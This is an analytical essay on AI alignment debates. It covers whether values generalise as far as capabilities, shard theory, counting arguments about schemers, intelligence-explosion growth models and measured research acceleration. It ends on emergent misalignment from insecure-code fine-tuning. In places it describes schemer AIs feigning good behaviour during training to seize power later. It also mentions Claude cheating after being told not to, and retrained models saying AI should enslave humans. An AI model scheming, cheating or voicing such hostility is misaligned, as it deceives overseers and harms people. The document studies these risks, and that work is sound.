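Millidge argues that alignment should generalise further than ability does, the reverse of what Soares predicts. He started from a suspicion, mentioned in passing in a paper on training language models, that reward models usually generalise better than the models they train. He came to think this was true of judgement in general.

Byrnes's main reason is that it's easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one. Young children know what they want, and when things have gone wrong, long before they can do much about it. Byrnes himself firmly opposes creating a man-made plague, though he has no idea how to do it. If people can pass on opinions like this to an AI, it could have sensible views about actions that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

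Millidge adds that uncertainty does less harm when an AI is judging a plan than when it is working out how to do something. Assuming the worst doesn't help an AI that doesn't know how to build a bridge, but an AI that can't tell whether a plan is acceptable can assume that it isn't and leave it alone. It will miss some good plans this way, though that may be worthwhile for a very powerful system.

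The comparison with proofs is weaker than it looks, because everything needed to check a proof is on the page. But people may need years to find out whether a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals was good. Millidge also says that people rarely mistake bad situations for good ones, but many slave owners sincerely defended slavery as a benefit to the enslaved.

He himself acknowledges a more technical problem. A reward model can be right about almost every answer people show it and still give high scores to a few terrible ones. If developers train a much more capable model to get the highest score it can, that model may find those answers. Good judgement can therefore generalise well to ordinary new situations and still fail when another model's training rewards it for finding mistakes in that judgement.

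*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives a different argument against the optimistic view. Training favours simple solutions, and the essay argues that this helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations much more than it helps "acting aligned". It doesn't predict that AIs will misunderstand what their supervisors want, but argues that they could have learned to care about something else.

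### Predicting values and having them

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* set off a long dispute about this gap. He stressed that people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a reasonable answer, whereas another machine might understand human values but lie about them or stay silent. Developers could in principle use GPT-4's answers as the standard that another system tries to satisfy.

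Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what the AI prefers, and that a model's predictions about moral conversation did little to help. He also argued that the most useful values for a safe AI are ones people don't have, such as a preference for having little effect on the world, so a model wouldn't absorb them from human writing. Another reader disagreed, arguing that people do write about these ideas and that a model can learn a concept from descriptions.

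A defender of MIRI compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random number and asking whoever picks up. Both are easy, but neither seems to solve much. Others answered that a stranger would know nothing about the decision and would think too slowly to keep up, while a language model inside a larger system could share that system's knowledge and follow its reasoning as it happened. This is a good answer, but the more closely the part that judges is tied to the part that acts, the more likely training meant to change one will change the other as well.

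Someone else asked Yudkowsky how he knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Nobody in the discussion had a test that would settle it. One reader, who mostly sided with MIRI, agreed that current models care about what people want, but thought the real question was whether much more powerful ones would do so robustly. He would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, without relying on separate filters to block bad requests and answers. This version of the question is more useful because researchers can at least try to trick a model and count how often they succeed.

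### Many drives instead of one

Even an AI that has taken on human values might be dangerous if one of them drove out all the rest. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner gave an influential reason to doubt that training has this effect. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes their view that human values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations.

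Reward creates a shard by strengthening whatever thoughts came just before it. If a friend smiles at someone's joke, the pleasure makes that person more likely to tell jokes and to decide to see the friend. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells another of Pope and Turner's examples, in which a baby enjoys some juice. At first this strengthens only the act of grabbing the juice pouch, but later it strengthens moving around to find the pouch, and eventually thinking about where it might be. The child ends up with a drive that can support elaborate plans but is mostly inactive when no juice is available. When several drives are active at once, they compete, and the winning plan usually has to satisfy more than one of them.

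On this theory, reward changes a system, but the system doesn't necessarily come to want reward. A contributor to the discussion of *Will capabilities generalise more* imagines an AI that admits to hating dogs, then denies having admitted it, and gets a low score for the lie. The AI might learn to be honest where a human would lie, or it might learn something much stranger, but it wouldn't necessarily learn to seek high scores.

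Pope and Turner thought something similar might happen in AI, since developers also train it by reinforcement. But their theory doesn't predict which drives a given training run will produce, or which will determine the system's behavior in a situation it has never encountered. Having many competing drives also doesn't stop some people from starting wars.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a related argument about language models in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He criticises the claim that training an AI on many different tasks will inevitably teach it to seek power, which he says assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much messier than that. In his account, models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from pretraining,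 and later training mostly selects among them. Later training can also teach a model how to go about its work, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from its goals alone.

Amodei describes a hypothesis about why this might happen. To predict the text of a novel, a model has to predict what each character would say next, so it learns to simulate characters. Later training may then make it consistently simulate one of them. Anthropic writes a long document, called a constitution, that describes the character it wants its model Claude to have. If the hypothesis is right, this document works rather like an author's notes on a character. The hypothesis would also help explain an experiment in which Claude cheated after being told not to and then behaved badly in other ways, as a villain in a story might.

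Pessimists can reply that power is still useful to an AI with several goals. An AI with a hundred mild preferences could satisfy more of them if nobody could switch it off. Readers of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, argued about whether Amodei had attacked a position that pessimists hold. He has a point about the step from wanting power to seizing it. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a system that also cares about honesty and the people around it gives something up when it seizes power.

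Amodei still treats misalignment as a real danger, though he says it isn't inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He says a model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, or decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality without having reasoned that power is useful. He expects models to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks. Amodei's company sells these models, so he has an interest in people believing that their makers can manage the risk, though he also calls for laws that would bind the company.

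### Counting goals

Many people who expect misalignment rely on an argument that doesn't depend on a theory of motives. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives its general form. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that a system could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival.

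The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to "schemers", AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power later. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals to get high scores, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well while people are watching. There are more possible schemers than honest AIs, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

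Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always memorise their training examples and never cope with new ones. Suppose developers train a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

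19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828

In the experiment, a network trained on only 992 examples of addition learned to add other pairs of numbers too. About 10^430,096,561 assignments fitted every example, and practically all of them give wrong answers for other pairs. Based on that count, one would have expected the network to memorise its examples and fail on everything else.

Networks that generalize badly aren't hard to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training somehow avoided all of these, even though many were close to the network it produced, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

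Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each side equally often. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into an event happening or not happening, the rule gives every event a 50% chance. Carlsmith told them he found a looser version of the argument more convincing, in which there are "lots of ways" for a model to end up scheming. They answered that there are also lots of ways to memorise the training data.

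They also doubt that an AI has a goal in the sense the argument depends on. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it generates far more plans, it might choose one in which the staff clean the room forever and never operate, leaving the patient untreated. It probably wouldn't choose to blackmail the hospital's administrator, because blackmail doesn't look much like the safe operations in its training data. This makes a takeover seem less likely.

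Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Byrnes replied in the comments that they had refuted a version of the counting argument that nobody should hold. Training favours simple functions, and addition is far simpler than a rule that adds correctly for 992 pairs of numbers and produces nonsense for the rest. A proper count weights the possibilities accordingly, and so correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. But Byrnes thinks it still predicts trouble with goals, because a wrong rule for addition can cause errors in training, while a capable schemer deliberately gives the right answers.

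Once the possibilities have weights, though, the conclusion depends mostly on those weights. A million bad goals with a probability of one in a billion each add up to only 0.1%. Another reader gave the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be quite sure that its true chance of landing heads is close to 60%. Byrnes also accepted that lying takes extra computation, since a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story. He counts this as evidence against scheming, but possibly very weak evidence.

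An experiment that came up in the same discussion partly supports both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin rather than follow one of the many stranger rules that would have fitted the same levels. Training can therefore produce the wrong goal when the examples also fit that goal, and a few good examples can fix this if somebody notices the problem.

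The naive count fails, but that doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. The argument always allowed for a strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and optimists think pretraining on human writing provides one. Experiments are needed to test whether it does. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for presenting no theory that data could refute. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, worries that people have already taken policy proposals to Washington based on unsound arguments like the count.

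### Limits of reach and limits of force

People who call a trained system's intuitions limited may mean limited in reach or in force. A system has limited reach if its judgement gets worse in situations unlike its training data. It has limited force if it doesn't pursue any single aim without restraint. An AI that schedules ambulances might make poor decisions in its first earthquake because its reach is limited. If its force is limited too, it won't cut the average response time by refusing to send ambulances to distant villages, even when it is certain that this would work.

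Limited force has a simple mathematical form in some kinds of training. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. Belrose and Pope describe this as a way of updating a belief, in which the pretrained model supplies the starting point and the score counts as evidence. If the training works perfectly, then

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

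where β sets how strong the penalty is. We can apply this to Byrnes's example, in which a pure search picks forced drugging because it would make someone happy with a probability of 0.99, against 0.9 for good company. Suppose instead that developers start from a model of how people behave, which gives good company a probability of one in ten and forced drugging one in a billion. If β is 0.1, the drug's better score multiplies its relative odds by only about 2.5, and good company remains about 40 million times likelier. If β is 0.004, the same difference in score multiplies the odds by about six billion, and the drug becomes roughly 60 times likelier.

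In this example, nearly all the restraint comes from the human starting point and lasts only while β is high enough. Developers have a reason to lower β, because a brilliant plan that no person would think of also starts with a tiny probability. If they train hard enough to find such plans, they may also find the drug. The example illustrates Byrnes's dilemma between imitation and search with numbers. Developers can reduce the danger by scoring plans for consent as well as happiness, or by searching hard only in subjects such as mathematics, where a strange answer does no harm.

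A system could also lose its limits of reach and keep its limits of force. It might understand every science better than any human expert and still have many moderate aims that hold one another in check, much like the weak constraints Loosemore imagined. The opposite is also possible. The computer that prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar for Dantzig's diet had almost no understanding of food and pursued its one objective without restraint.

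An AI is more dangerous in strange situations if its abilities hold up there but its grasp of what people want doesn't, because it can then act effectively on bad judgement. If its abilities fail too, it can do less harm. Amodei reports that training a model's general character seems to carry over well to new situations, though he says there is no way to be sure. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results. Whether a model got extra training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs affected its behaviour on questions close to that training, but made little difference in realistic conversations and tasks.

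### How far models reach beyond their training

Byrnes thinks a mind goes beyond what it was taught by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Sometimes people can select ideas by testing them against the world, such as by seeing whether a bridge stands or falls. Mathematicians often manage without such a test because they can sense whether an idea is coherent, an ability Byrnes calls discernment. He argued that the AI models available when he wrote his review couldn't yet do all of this on their own, and that people had to select the good ideas for them.

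In mathematics, software can select the proofs that work from those a model suggests. Systems such as AlphaProof search for plausible proofs and test them with a proof checker. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. His description fits two conjectures from 1966, which mathematicians proved that year using a method a language model had suggested.

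Progress of this kind is evidence against the idea that a system trained on human data can only restate what people already know. It is weaker evidence about subjects where nobody can check the answer. Developers hope that a model trained on checkable problems will also reason better about other subjects. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes writes that early reasoning models got better at new problems in science and mathematics, but he had heard that they got slightly worse at poetry.

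METR's poor results on judgement tasks in November 2026 fit the same pattern, since no software can determine whether a new evaluation is worth running.

One of those results fits poorly with Millidge's argument, because the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task of judging rather than doing. He could fairly answer that they might have been even worse at writing the arguments. People also write far more about right and wrong than about what makes a philosophical argument good, so a model's moral judgement might generalise further.

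None of these results shows much about how strongly a model pursues its aims. A model can find a remarkable proof whether it has one overriding aim or hundreds of weak ones, because proving a theorem rarely requires it to choose between its task and anything else it might care about.

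## How strong the self-improvement loop is

Many results in AI research, like those in mathematics, are easy to check. For example, researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's errors. AI may therefore become good at improving AI before it becomes good at running a hospital. An intelligence explosion would also require better AI to add research effort faster than the problems get harder. Economists have an equation for this, and several groups have recently tried to estimate its parameters.

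### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that if A doubles, developers need half as much computing to reach the same performance. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return to parallel effort. It is at most 1 and usually lower, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage rate of improvement halves by the time software has become four times as efficient.

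Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

and k collects the constants. The growth exponent r is above 1 when λ is larger than β. The extra AI researchers then more than make up for the harder problems, and the percentage rate of growth keeps rising. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

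Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 0.693 a year, which would double it in exactly one year if the rate held. The time it takes to reach a given level is

t = (1 − A^(1−r)) / (0.693(r − 1))

unless r is exactly 1, when every doubling takes a year.

| Growth exponent r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 months | 2 weeks | 2.8 years |
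| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 13 months | 7 years | 34 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The three cases end up very far apart, but after one year A is about 2.3, 2.0 and 1.9, respectively. Researchers would need much better measurements of AI progress than they have now to tell the cases apart early on.

Many authors use the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead, partly because it is easier to estimate from history. In Jones's equation, when research effort and efficiency both grow at steady percentage rates, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort equals λ/β. This ratio passes 1 at the same point as the growth exponent, but the two generally differ otherwise. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, the ratio is 3 and the exponent is 1.4. Calling λ/β the "returns ratio" and keeping r for the exponent avoids confusion.

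The equation describes a growing number of AI researchers whose intelligence stays the same, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Growth without an asymptote

With r = 1.5, A in the example above reaches infinity after 2.9 years. Any exponent above 1 gives a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, and people who write about a technological "singularity" sometimes have this kind of curve in mind, though hardly anyone thinks a real quantity would become infinite. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards such a vertical asymptote, although many models are built as if it couldn't.

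His simplest counterexample replaces A^r with A log A. This could happen if each AI researcher contributed slightly more as the number of researchers grew, because they learned from one another. A would then grow as an exponential of an exponential, which would eventually overtake any ordinary exponential but still be finite on every date.

Such cases are rare as long as improvement is continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. In reality, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time", a term physicists use for nuclear chain reactions. (In Chicago Pile-1, delayed neutrons made the average generation long enough for people to control the reaction.) If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period,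 and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be much faster than exponential, but it can't reach an asymptote, however large each improvement is.

An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead took two years divided by its number in the sequence (two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on), the times would still shrink towards zero, but their total would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote. The size of each gain matters little, since even a fixed gain per generation would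 be enough if the generations got shorter fast enough.

Ord argues that the quickest self-improvement loops improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of gains early. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better pretraining run takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin at the pace of human research and speed up as AI shortened the loop. It would settle into much faster exponential growth once the loop couldn't get any shorter, then level off as the software approached some limit.

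None of this makes self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, the world would still get a decade of progress every year. More troublingly, Ord's result implies that no stretch of measured growth can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because later growth depends on returns that nobody has observed yet.

### Can researchers replace computers?

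AIs that do research need computers both to run on and to test their ideas. An AI company could have a million brilliant AI researchers waiting for the results of the same few experiments. Economists analyse this problem using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research labour increases a thousandfold while computing power for experiments stays the same, and the standard formula gives the two inputs equal weight.

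| Elasticity of substitution σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

If σ is 0.5, even a billionfold increase in labour could at most double output. A shortage of computing therefore stops an explosion when σ is below 1, unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They usually get harder to find.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying much more computing per researcher, that suggests computing can replace researchers. Their first model measures this response directly and gives σ = 2.58, which would easily allow an intelligence explosion.

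Their second model assumes that testing an improvement to a large model takes a large experiment, so it counts how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run. Those models had grown so quickly that each such experiment had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as computing got cheaper. The resulting estimate is σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

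The two models use the same 27 yearly observations but give opposite results, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Another estimate for OpenAI in the same year puts experiments at 90% of its research and development computing and final training runs at 10%. Using the wrong fraction wouldn't affect the result if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second model's estimate in particular could be badly off.

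Researchers seem less worried about a shortage of computing power. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, interviewed some who thought they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. But researchers who can prioritise well with a tenth might not manage with a thousandth.

Better AI also brings in revenue that companies can spend on more computers, which adds a second, slower feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in one of its models, but notes that power, capital and local opposition could limit it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

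### Estimates for a fully automated laboratory

The best-known forecast of an explosion from software alone is Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine that a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They simulate what happens next while the amount of computing stays fixed.

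The simulation depends on three uncertain quantities. Software progress initially speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The returns ratio, adjusted for the need to run experiments, lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The software can become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden drew thousands of combinations from these ranges. More than three years of AI progress happened in less than one year in about 60% of them, and more than ten years of progress happened in one year in about 20%.

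The 60% figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress and more computing the other half. An eightfold speed-up in software alone would therefore give four years of progress in a year before any feedback began. A returns ratio somewhat below 1 would slow progress, but often too late to prevent three years' worth in the first year. Yet the evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. In one survey they use, five researchers' estimates of the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times.

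The forecast also starts after someone has fully automated AI research and assumes that no one pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, so the 60% is not the chance of an explosion by any particular date. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, which makes their results much too high if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right. They say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Their forecast is still more cautious than *AI 2027*, whose median scenario is faster than about 80% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

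Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, reach a similar conclusion in a September 2026 paper. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and the paper argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper cites historical studies of three areas of AI research that put the returns to research effort at about 1.2 to 1.9, according to *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report (Dong, 2026). Anything above 1 means acceleration. If research were fully automated and such returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

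Past gains from better algorithms may overstate what AIs doing research could achieve with a fixed number of computers. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms had made training about 2.5 times more efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many discoveries help only on bigger computers, researchers who can't get bigger computers will gain less from them. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possibility, but they also suggest that people may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they knew larger computers were coming, and that AIs with a fixed budget might look for different ones.

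### Is the loop strong enough now?

Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen after AI takes over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in human labour or computing. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5

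The loop keeps accelerating on its own if the result is above 1. The return to research, or returns ratio, is estimated at about 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between computing and scores on the index. It implies that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. To keep growth from slowing, those seven points have to triple research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

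The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its model Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a recent version, scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear and may have been zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining over this period, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

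Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the shortfall is much larger and that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He credits his chart of the loop's strength to the same model, but its creators' own numbers imply a shortfall of less than twofold. Putting other published values into their formula easily changes the answer.

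| Productivity gain over 16 points | Yearly growth in software efficiency | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 3 times | 7.3 times |
| 4 times | 10 times | Already strong enough |

The gains of 1.4 and 2 times are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, and the lower one puts the shortfall in the middle of Naam's range. The tenfold growth in efficiency is a 2026 estimate that counts improvements at every stage of development, not only pretraining, and it puts the loop over the threshold. But research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold lately, which would lower the result. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

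Published estimates range from a sevenfold shortfall to no shortfall, so neither Naam's conclusion nor the opposite one is secure. In a METR note about the paper, two of its authors call their calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop's strength is also changing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, though each was a single generation. An average over 16 points can be much lower than the gain on the latest ones. Naam says he is discussing fully autonomous self-improvement, but data from a period when people still did most of the research are a poor guide to it.

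However, a burst of acceleration could end quickly. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on the other step. Some parts also have a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use. The record of research getting harder in other industries, which Thorstad relies on, supports Naam here. But better technology didn't produce more researchers in those industries, so the record is evidence about β and provides little evidence about the feedback that AI would add.

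### What the laboratories report

Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. By May, AI was writing more than 80% of the code the company accepted, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

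A 26-fold increase in five months in the share of work that AI does doesn't make research 26 times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can now instantly do work that used to fill 26 of them. If nothing else changes, the project takes 74 days, so it goes only 1.35 times as fast. It goes twice as fast if AI does half the work, ten times as fast if AI does 90%, and a hundred times as fast if AI does 99%. Research can therefore speed up only a little during years of steadily rising automation, then speed up enormously as AI takes over the last few tasks.

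The true effect could also be smaller than the share suggests. If AI runs extra experiments that people would not otherwise have run, its share of the work rises without saving any time. The effect could also be larger, because AI may help people with the other 74%. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The confidential version gave a central estimate of just below two, well above the 1.35 that the automated share alone would give.

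METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating whether the company's models were improving faster, and published its results in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the investigators were confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

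This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, and it weakens Naam's claim six weeks earlier that there were no signs of acceleration. The estimate is still quite uncertain, because different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress may have sped up much less on research that takes judgement.

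Anthropic's redactions also keep outsiders from checking most of it. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models for the work.

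Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company will consider it met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regards a twofold speed-up at this point as several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

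Even a reliable measurement of a twofold speed-up wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. In the earlier example with a growth exponent of 0.7, if AI suddenly doubled the pace of research, ten doublings would take 17 years instead of 34, but each would still take longer than the last. With an exponent of 1.5, the same boost would cut the time for ten doublings from 2.8 years to 1.4, and each would take less time than the last. The speed-up would look the same at first in both cases. Extrapolations that reach superintelligence within a year, like the one Cotra describes, assume that each speed-up causes the next, which nobody has measured.

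### The measurement that would decide it

The missing number is how much more progress the same researchers, with the same computers, make when they get a slightly better model. A company could measure this by randomly assigning its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others, while holding their computing budgets fixed. After several months, it would compare how much each group had improved the efficiency of training. If the newer model scored three points higher on the Epoch index, its users would need to make about 50% more progress than the other group to reach the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. Better estimates of the other two numbers in their formula would change this threshold.

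Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of this kind because existing studies mostly compare working with AI to working without it. That comparison can show a large benefit even if each new model helps only slightly more than the last. Asking researchers how much AI helps can't replace such a trial. A 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, so people's impressions of their speed need checking against what they finish.

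A second experiment could address the disagreement about computing. A company could randomly vary both the number of researchers and the size of their experimental budgets to measure directly how well one replaces the other. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding AI researchers instead of human ones. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the people, twice the computing, or both.

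Companies could publish some of the other necessary figures without running any experiments. Outsiders don't know how much the companies spend on running AI for their own research, or exactly how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024. Ord would also require them to report generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If those times stopped falling, growth could still be very fast, but the most extreme scenarios would become less likely.

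A trial lasting a few months would probably miss the rare idea that changes the whole field, and if the loop were close to the threshold, the result might be too noisy to show which side it was on. Companies would also have to repeat the trial with each new model, because a loop that falls short with one generation of AI could pass the threshold with the next. If the returns resemble those in the faster scenarios, there might be little time between the two measurements.

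## Whether trained values hold as AI becomes more capable

A strong self-improvement loop would be much less alarming if each new generation of AI reliably kept the values trained into the last one. Researchers can't test this on future systems, but they can train today's models more intensively or put them in unfamiliar situations and see whether their behavior changes.

### What each side predicts

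Optimists such as Millidge expect good values to spread to new situations along with abilities, and perhaps before them. They expect a model that has learned to be honest with customers to also be honest when it runs experiments or supervises other AIs. They expect its lapses to be scattered, and more training to reduce them.

Pessimists expect trained values to weaken as developers train models harder for results. Byrnes's dilemma implies that the more a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people, the more weight it is likely to give its score and the less it is likely to give how it achieves that score. Soares's "sharp left turn" argument does not imply this about today's models.

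A model with good values will look the same in most tests as a model that behaves well only because this earns high scores. The two behave differently when good behaviour no longer earns high scores, so researchers have looked for ways to create such situations.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples of programming help. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied it with a security flaw that it didn't mention. None of the examples dealt with ethics, politics or AI. Yet when the researchers asked the retrained model a set of open questions on unrelated subjects, it gave hostile answers about a fifth of the time. It said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

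*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model built for programming. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The educational examples contained the same flaws but implied something different about whoever wrote the code. A teacher may have a good reason to supply a flawed program on request, but someone who slips a flaw into a beginner's program is careless or malicious. The model trained without the educational context seems to have learned that it was a careless or malicious assistant, and to have answered other questions accordingly.

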